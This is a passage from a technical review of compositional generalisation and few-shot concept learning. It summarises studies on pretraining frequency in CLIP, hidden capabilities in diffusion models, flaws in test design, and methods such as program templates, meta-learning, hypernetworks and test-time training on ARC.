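Individual concepts also vary greatly in how often they appear in training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues compared how often concepts occurred in large pretraining collections with how well models handled them in classification, retrieval and image generation. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so if going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, gaining another ten requires going to 10,000. This suggested that much of what researchers had called "zero-shot" ability,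 meaning success on a task without examples of it, depended on how often the concepts had appeared in pretraining.

Two papers from 2025 extended this to combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* used test images containing several objects that had each appeared in pretraining, but never together. CLIP tended to retrieve these images better when the individual objects had been more common in pretraining, and this held across different architectures and amounts of data.

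*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how often concepts occur together, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))]

If two concepts each appear in 1% of captions, chance alone would put them together in one caption in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one in 1,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI, the natural log of that ratio, is about 2.3. On synthetic images of concept pairs, the correlation between PMI and CLIP's accuracy was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18%. Larger models improved only a little. A correlation this high must come from averages over groups of images, because CLIP is either right or wrong on a single image. PMI is therefore a much weaker guide to errors on individual images.

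Models already lose some accuracy on rare pairings, so unseen pairings look like the extreme case of rarity rather than a separate category. These results do not prove that low frequency causes the drop, though, because common concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons.

### Abilities that a prompt fails to bring out

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test did not bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, separated these two cases in small diffusion models. They trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on drawing small blue circles.

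With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Park and colleagues then tried either exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), or adding the direction for "blue" to the model's internal activity. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps and in none before that.

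The models had therefore learned to vary size and colour separately before ordinary prompts could make them do so. Park and colleagues also took the prompt-processing part of the network from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier versions of the same model. These versions could then draw small blue circles, starting from about the same point in training as with the other two methods. After 6,000 steps, the models mainly still had to learn to connect the prompt to the ability.

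The order in which the model learned the concepts depended on how strongly each one changed the image. When the difference in size was more conspicuous than the difference in colour, a prompt for a small blue circle at first produced small red circles. Someone who tested the model at that stage would conclude that it could not combine the two concepts.

The effect also appeared with photographs of celebrities. In the training images, some men wore hats but no women did. After two million training steps, ordinary prompts still did not reliably produce a woman in a hat. Changing the model's internal activity did, and the accuracy of this method rose at around 500,000 steps. Most of the other evidence comes from simple synthetic images, and Park and colleagues present the general claim as a hypothesis.

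Inversion can likewise reach abilities that words miss, as it did in the shapes study, where learned embeddings worked far better than written descriptions.

### Small losses that multiply

Scoring can also make a moderate loss look large. If a test counts an answer as correct only when every part is right, and errors on the parts are independent, the accuracy on whole answers is the product of the accuracies on the parts.

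| Accuracy on each part | Two parts | Three parts | Sixteen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| 97% | 94% | 91% | 61% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 19% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 3% |

Brady and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the model got three labels right. Their scores of 53.2% and 64.8% on unseen textures correspond to about 81% and 87% per label if the errors are independent. On the face photographs that Wang and colleagues tested, the score fell from 80.8% to 65.6%. By the same calculation, that is a fall from about 93% to 87% per attribute.

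Multiplying per-label accuracies doesn't explain the failure on backgrounds. A score of 7.9% still corresponds to only 43% per label, and the encoders trained with labels did far worse. Errors are also rarely independent. If one label is much harder than the others, it accounts for most of the loss, which the average per label doesn't show. Detecting this requires the accuracy of each part as well as the combined score. The same applies to the shapes, because a combination of two relations counts as correct only when both hold.

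### Combinations that are new only in name

The design of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* by training models on some sequences of simple text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and testing them on others.

Two different sequences of operations can have the same effect. Sorting the letters of "banana" gives "aaabnn", and then keeping only the vowels leaves "aaa". Keeping the vowels first and then sorting gives the same result, and the two orders agree for every other word. A model that has learned one order can therefore pass a test on the other without learning to combine the operations.

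Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Models trained only on final answers scored about 0% when no test sequence had an equivalent and roughly 80% when all of them did. In another test, each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so no two sequences were equivalent. The same kind of model scored exactly 0%, even on sequences of just two operations. Models trained to write out each intermediate result remained nearly perfect on sequences as long as those in training.

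Partial overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. Pruthi and colleagues tested models on sequences that had no equivalents in the training set. When they counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, models scored 84%. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, the score fell to 4%. Most of the apparent success had come from test sequences that agreed with training sequences on some inputs.

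Both kinds of model also performed worse when an operation appeared in different positions, or next to different operations, than in training. Pruthi and colleagues call this change a shift in module coverage. A random train-test split can hide the weakness by keeping such shifts small, and a badly unbalanced split can make a model look unable to combine anything.

The effect of equivalents also appeared when the language model Llama3-8B had to predict the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially if the training programs included other implementations of the tested functions, but very little otherwise. This remained true when Pruthi and colleagues replaced the function names with random strings. They could not control the structure of these real programs as closely as that of the text operations, so other similarities between the programs may have contributed.

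They conclude that a test should count a combination as new only if its overall effect is new. By that standard, the combinations in the shapes study may not be new, because the training data may already have contained arrangements in which both relations held.

### Where large models stand

Most of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and many were trained from scratch, so their failures don't show that larger models would fail too. Large models already do much harder things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, and AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

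Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When these models answered each question four times, each got at least one of the 16 answers right in every group. On average, they got all 16 right in 85.8% of groups.

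Accuracies multiply here too. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers by all 18 models, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

These scores understate everyday performance because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of five, later seven, had failed it in four attempts. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Individual volunteers answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, without tools and usually in about a minute.

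The exam was not designed to compare familiar combinations with unseen ones, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors come from gaps in the training data. Outsiders can't check this for most large models because they don't know what is in the training data. If a model answers correctly about a penguin in a desert, it may have combined the two concepts, or it may have trained on a similar picture.

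## How other few-shot learners handle unfamiliar concepts

Five demonstrations contain little information about a new concept, so a few-shot learner depends heavily on what its designers built in or what it learned in earlier training. With inversion, most of this prior knowledge is in the frozen generator, and the learner adjusts only the generator's input. Other methods write a short program, rely on examples in a model's prompt, or change the network's parameters. They can represent some concepts that inversion misses, but each has its own limits.

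### Writing a program that draws the concept

*Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie, 2024) presents a system that takes five pictures of a concept and writes a partial program, called a "Template Program", that could be completed to draw each of them. The fixed part of the program holds what the pictures have in common. Holes stand for parts whose structure varies, and free numbers stand for varying positions and sizes.

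For layouts of coloured shapes, the programming language has squares, circles and triangles, with commands to move, scale and colour them. Its symmetry commands reflect a shape or repeat it in a row or around a centre. One neural network produces the template from the five pictures, and two others fill its holes and choose the numbers for each picture.

The system compares many candidate templates and keeps the one with the lowest value of

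reconstruction error + 0.001 × Σ(|z| − |T|)

Here |T| is the number of symbols in the template, |z| is the number in the complete program for one picture, and the sum runs over the five pictures. Suppose each complete program has 12 symbols. A template that fixes 9 of them adds a penalty of 0.001 × 5 × 3 = 0.015. A template with only a hole can fit any five pictures, but it adds 0.001 × 5 × 11 = 0.055. The system therefore selects the 9-symbol template unless it raises the total reconstruction error by more than 0.04. The penalty is a form of regularisation because it gives a worse score to explaining each picture separately.

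Jones and colleagues first trained the networks on random programs in the language, then on pictures of 216 concepts without giving them the correct programs. The 168 test concepts had three levels of difficulty:

- Easy concepts combined familiar attributes in a new way, such as a chair seen from the side.
- Medium concepts had an attribute that never occurred in training, such as a crab's raised arms.
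- Hard concepts came from a family of objects absent from training, such as turtles or bookshelves.

The easy concepts are unseen combinations, while the medium and hard ones involve unseen concept values. Jones and colleagues say that the quality of their program-based drawings fell as the concepts got harder, but less than with other methods. They support this with sample pictures but give no separate scores for each difficulty level. In these samples, a neural network trained on the same concepts did reasonably well on the chair but produced nonsense on the less familiar concepts. Averaged over all the test concepts, a classifier gave the program-based drawings a 90.9% probability of belonging to the right concept, compared with 77.0% for the network's drawings.

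They also measured how well the programs reproduced the input pictures. The overlap was 0.972 for training concepts and 0.909 for test concepts. The test overlap rose to 0.937 when the search took about 20 seconds per group of pictures instead of one, so part of the drop on unfamiliar concepts came from the search. The same was true when Wang and colleagues looked for objects from a single starting point.

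The concept "circle" from the shapes study shows how much the choice of language matters. A short program can describe three identical squares at equal intervals around a centre, because the language has a command for this arrangement. A circle, a triangle and a square in the same arrangement are harder to describe, because that command only makes copies of one thing. A template can fix a value or use it twice, but it cannot require that three distances be equal. For such a learner, a concept is far from the training data if its description in the given language is long or impossible, even if its pictures look similar to the training pictures.

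A narrower language leaves less to learn from the examples but excludes more concepts. *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* (Arriaga, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every object is a single sphere, cube or cylinder. Its method describes an object with 13 numbers for its shape, size, position and material, and finds likely values by rendering candidates and comparing them with the image. Given five images of each of five objects, it recognised further images 98.9% of the time when the objects were simple shapes, but only 71.3% of the time when they were everyday objects such as mugs and power drills. Guessing would give 20%. At best, the method can describe a power drill as a box or cylinder of roughly the right size and colour, which is often enough to tell it from an apple but is a poor representation of a drill.

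### Inferring what a demonstrator wanted

Programs can also describe goals. A robot that watches someone put a spatula and then a brush into a pot could infer many things about the task, such as that the order depends on size or that the utensils must stay upright. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) searches for a short Python program that turns a scene into a list of goals and constraints. A planner then computes the movements, so the same program can produce different movements in a new scene.

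The search takes one to three demonstrations and repeats these steps:

1. A vision-language model proposes several programs that might explain the demonstrations.
2. The planner estimates how likely a reasonably efficient person with each goal would be to act as the demonstrator did.
3. The model receives the scores and proposes improved programs.

The score approximates Bayes' rule:

p(E | D) ∝ p(E) ∏ₖ p(τₖ | sₖ, E)

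E is a program, D is the set of demonstrations, and τₖ is the movement in demonstration k, which started from scene sₖ. In the model, a demonstrator chooses a plan with probability proportional to exp(−βF), where F is the plan's cost and β controls how strongly people prefer plans with lower F.

Suppose someone carries a mug across a table by way of a coaster. The direct route takes 2 units of effort and the detour takes 4, with β = 1. If the goal is only to reach the other side, the probability of the detour is e⁻⁴/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. If the goal includes stopping at the coaster, the detour is the only suitable plan and its probability is 1. One demonstration therefore favours the second goal by a factor of about 8, and three favour it by about 590, so a few examples can settle which goal the person has when one leaves it uncertain.

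The main test used 35 simulated tasks of moving blocks on a table. On the 25 tasks about positions and order, the method succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, while the same vision-language model without the planner's scores succeeded in 22%. After one demonstration the rates were 30% and 19%, so the two extra demonstrations helped little without the scores. The other ten tasks added conditions or counting, such as moving the circles only if there is a triangle. On these, the rates were 24% and 14%, a gap of less than two standard errors.

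Zandonati and colleagues also tried four long tasks on a real robot arm. From one demonstration, their method found a program equivalent to the intended one for three of the tasks. The resulting plans achieved the goal in 42% of new scenes, and in 57% after three demonstrations. Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model found none of the four programs, yet 10% of its plans succeeded after three demonstrations. The team attributes these successes to coincidence, since an incomplete goal can still produce the right result in an easy scene.

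This method starts with a vision-language model that supplies common sense about what people are likely to want, and a planner that supplies every available operation. On the robot arm, these operations were picking up, moving and placing, and the method learns no new ones. It therefore could not do the shapes study's task of pushing a circle across a book, however many demonstrations it was given, unless someone added pushing to the planner.

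### Correct predictions without the correct concept

Like inversion, in-context learning leaves the model's parameters fixed, so the examples in the prompt can only bring out computations the model already has.

A coincidental success like the robot's is hard to detect if a test checks only the answers. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) therefore asked language models to classify new cases and state the rule. Each case had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and a rule based on at most three or four of them determined its label. For example, a label might be positive if attribute 1 is at least medium and attribute 5 is at most medium. Some rules required every condition to hold (AND), some required at least one (OR), and others required two out of three or three out of four.

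The prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled cases, a lot for few-shot learning. Liu and colleagues checked by computer how many rules of the permitted kind fitted them. Only one did in every set of 200 and in all but one of the sets of 100. For AND rules, about 15 cases were typically enough to identify the rule. Ambiguous examples therefore cannot explain the failures, although they could in most few-shot experiments.

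Four open models classified 67% to 83% of new cases correctly, where guessing gives 50%. When a program applied the models' stated rules, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The models never named exactly the right attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes as relevant, which is nearly all of them. The stated rules also gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the cases that the same model had classified correctly.

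The models' predictions evidently did not come from the rules they generated. A model could do better than chance without a rule by comparing a new case with similar ones in the prompt, but Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A hint naming the relevant attributes raised the share of fully correct AND rules to between 19% and 84%, depending on the model, but the share stayed at zero for the other kinds of rule. Giving both the attributes and their permitted values raised it to at least 81% for AND and OR rules. But for these rules, the two hints together give the complete answer, so the high scores mainly show that the models could restate what was in the prompt.

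Training had a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on rules that required two of three conditions or three of four.

| Training | Correct predictions | Fully correct rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and predicting | 98% | 97% |

The model in the middle row learned to state rules but lost its ability to classify cases. The model in the bottom row kept both abilities, and it also stated 94% of AND rules and 98% of OR rules correctly, though it was trained on neither. This is a modest step, because only the required number was new. With three conditions, AND means "three out of three" and OR means "one out of three".

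The four larger models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind today's best. Asking them to reason step by step did not reliably improve the rules they stated, but this is weak evidence about current models, whose training emphasizes reasoning much more.

### Training a network to combine

If a word always has the same meaning in training, a network can memorise it together with the phrases in which it occurs. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, prevented this by changing the meanings between training tasks, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. In one task the invented word "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "repeat three times", while in the next both words mean something else. Each task includes a few examples of how its words work, and the network has to carry out a new instruction.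 Because memorised meanings don't help, training favours a general procedure for inferring meanings from the examples and combining them. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network infers the meanings of new words from examples in the prompt.

Lake and Baroni taught people and the network the same invented language from 14 examples. On new instructions, people followed the language's rules about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made similar mistakes, such as treating a word for an operation as the name of a single colour. Some of this similarity came from the training answers, which included typical human errors.

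Lake and Baroni considered seven models. Symbolic models applied the rules perfectly but were too rigid to match people, while ordinary networks were flexible but did not combine words systematically. Only meta-learning for compositionality was both systematic and flexible.

The network could learn new words from the prompt, but it handled only the kinds of structure that its training tasks had required. On two standard language benchmarks, its error rate was below 1% when familiar words appeared in new combinations, but 100% when the correct output was longer than any in training or the sentence was more deeply nested.

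Later tests extended the method beyond language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a network with 5.7 million parameters on transformations of small coloured grids. On unseen combinations of transformations, the network did about as well as an 8-billion-parameter language model trained further on each test problem, and clearly better than several general-purpose models of the time.

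*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many related tasks could combine concepts from its prompt much as people do, even where ordinary learning through parameter changes failed. Large language models could do the same, although nobody had designed their training to produce this ability. One possible explanation is that predicting some passages in a huge text collection well requires combining ideas introduced earlier in the passage, which would have a similar effect to Lake and Baroni's changing meanings.

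The order in which training introduces words can matter too. Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, trained simulated agents by trial and error to follow instructions such as "green capsule on red cube". Agents that started with two or four prepositions and later practised all eight reached 80% success in training and about 76% on combinations held back for testing. Agents that began with all eight had still not learned the task after 3.5 million attempts, and scored 25% on the test, no better than guessing. This is not few-shot learning, but it shows that how training introduces words can determine whether agents with the same architecture learn to combine them.

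### What changing the parameters adds and risks

A learner that can change a network's parameters can represent every concept the frozen network can, because it can leave the parameters as they are. It can sometimes represent others too. Suppose a frozen network computes y = c + 2x and inversion chooses the input c. Inversion can move this line up or down, but the slope is always 2, so it cannot represent y = 3x. A learner that can also change the slope can represent that line exactly.

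However, more settings now fit the same examples. If the only example is x = 1 and y = 3, the frozen network fits it only with c = 1, which predicts 21 at x = 10. With a free slope, c = 0 with slope 3 and c = −2 with slope 5 also fit, and they predict 30 and 48. The correct answer, 30, is now possible, but infinitely many others fit the example equally well. A learner that changes parameters therefore needs more examples, or regularisation that makes the right choice more likely.

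MAML, an older method, learns starting parameters from which a few gradient steps should be enough for a new task. Arriaga and colleagues trained it on 180 images of simple shapes and compared it with their own method. With five images of each object, it recognised simple shapes 87.5% of the time but everyday objects only 32.7% of the time. Its accuracy on everyday objects was higher, at 47.2%, with only one image of each, so the extra images seem to have hurt. But its results were erratic in general. Accuracy on simple shapes fell to 32.4% with larger images, so the small training set may be as much to blame as changing the parameters at test time.

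### Generating a small network from three examples

A learner can also produce all its parameters in one step, without training on the new task. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) did this for puzzles made of rows of coloured cells. Three pairs of rows show a rule, such as "move the block one cell" or "mirror the pattern", and the solver must apply it to a fourth row. A network called a hypernetwork takes the three pairs and outputs the parameters of a much smaller network. The small network then applies the rule without receiving the examples.

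Each rule is easy to represent. When Fehr and Torr trained a separate network with 2,400 parameters on each of 14 rules, the networks averaged 98.9% accuracy. A single network of that size reached only 74.0% on all the rules together, even when its input included the name of the rule.

The difficulty was generating the right small network for an unfamiliar rule. Fehr and Torr counted an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

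| Input to the hypernetwork | Familiar rules | Unseen combinations of two rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and the name of the rule | 93.0% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Examples only | 57.4% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

Replacing the name with neutral or combined information helped little on unseen combinations and unseen rules. The hypernetwork that had always received a name needed to learn less from the examples, so it did better on familiar rules and worse on everything else.

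The average of 9.1% comes mostly from one rule. Fehr and Torr left each of the 14 rules out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted rule was 96% for copying a pattern in one colour, between 4% and 20% for three other rules, and zero for the remaining ten. Without the copying rule, the average is 2.5%. The training data for that rule's test still included copying patterns in several colours, and a procedure that handles several colours will usually handle one. Accuracy was zero in the opposite case, with training on one colour and testing on several.

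The hypernetwork's design also limits which networks it can generate. Its last layer computes each of the 1,204 parameters as a weighted sum of the same eight numbers, so every network it can generate lies in an eight-dimensional slice of a 1,204-dimensional space. Training on the known rules determined where that slice is. In this respect, the method is more like searching for a concept embedding than freely adjusting the parameters. Using more than eight numbers would widen the range of possible networks, but the experiments do not show whether it would improve the results on new rules.

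The method also needs a large training set before it can learn from three examples. Fehr and Torr trained the hypernetwork on about 561,000 groups of examples, which they made by shifting and recolouring 560 original groups.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the parameters separately for each new problem. Researchers developed it largely on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids show a rule and the solver has to apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a model cannot rely on having practised that rule before. The usual procedure is as follows:

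1. Hide the answer to one of the solved pairs and use the other pairs as its examples, which turns the puzzle into several practice problems.
2. Make more practice problems by rotating or reflecting all the grids, or by exchanging colours.
3. Train a small set of additional parameters on these problems.
4. Solve the actual puzzle, then discard the additional parameters.

The extra parameters usually form LoRA modules, like those that Huang and colleagues combined. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a module of two matrices of width 16 has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. This small size limits how much training can change the model, and the extra practice problems rule out many solutions that fit the examples only by chance. Both are forms of regularisation. Using the practice problems also assumes that a puzzle stays valid when all of it is rotated or recoloured.

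In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used test-time training to solve 53% of a public set of ARC puzzles with an 8-billion-parameter language model. The method raised accuracy up to sixfold over models with only ordinary fine-tuning. Combining it with a program-writing system raised the score to 61.9%, about the average human score.

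In the 2025 ARC Prize, a competition that tightly limits computation, the winning entry used test-time training and scored about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder second version of the puzzles. Large general-purpose models passed 80% on that version in 2026, using much more computation per puzzle. A larger model may therefore already be able to follow a rule that a small model can follow only after its parameters change.

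### Results side by side

The tasks and scoring rules in this table differ too much to compare scores between rows. Even within a row, the scores for unseen combinations and unseen concept values sometimes come from different tests. An asterisk marks a result from a test that did not separate the two.

| Learner and task | What it adjusts for a new concept | What it assumes | Unseen combinations | Unseen concept values |
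|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, arrangements of shapes | Concept embeddings, sometimes composition weights | The concept is in the generator's range | 90% with fixed weights | 82% on average, 44% for "circle" |
| Template Programs, drawn layouts | A template, its holes and its numbers | The drawing language can describe the concept | No separate score | No separate score, but worse than for combinations |
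| Inverse graphics, object recognition | 13 numbers per object | Every object is a sphere, cube or cylinder | Not tested separately | 71% |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning, simulated block tasks | A Python program | The planner has the necessary operations and the demonstrator is fairly efficient | 59% on spatial tasks, 24% with added conditions or counting* | Included in the same scores* |
| In-context learning, stating rules | Internal activity only | The model already has the necessary computations | 0% to 6% without special training* | 94% to 98% for AND and OR after training on related rules |
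| Meta-learning for compositionality, invented and standard language tasks | Internal activity only | New tasks have the same kinds of structure as the training tasks | About 82% on the invented language | 0% on longer outputs and new sentence structures |
| Generated networks, rows of coloured cells | Eight numbers that determine 1,204 parameters | Useful networks lie in the slice found in training | 1% | 9%, mostly from one rule |
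| Test-time training, the first version of ARC | A small set of added parameters | Rotated and recoloured puzzles are still valid | 53%* | Included in the same score* |
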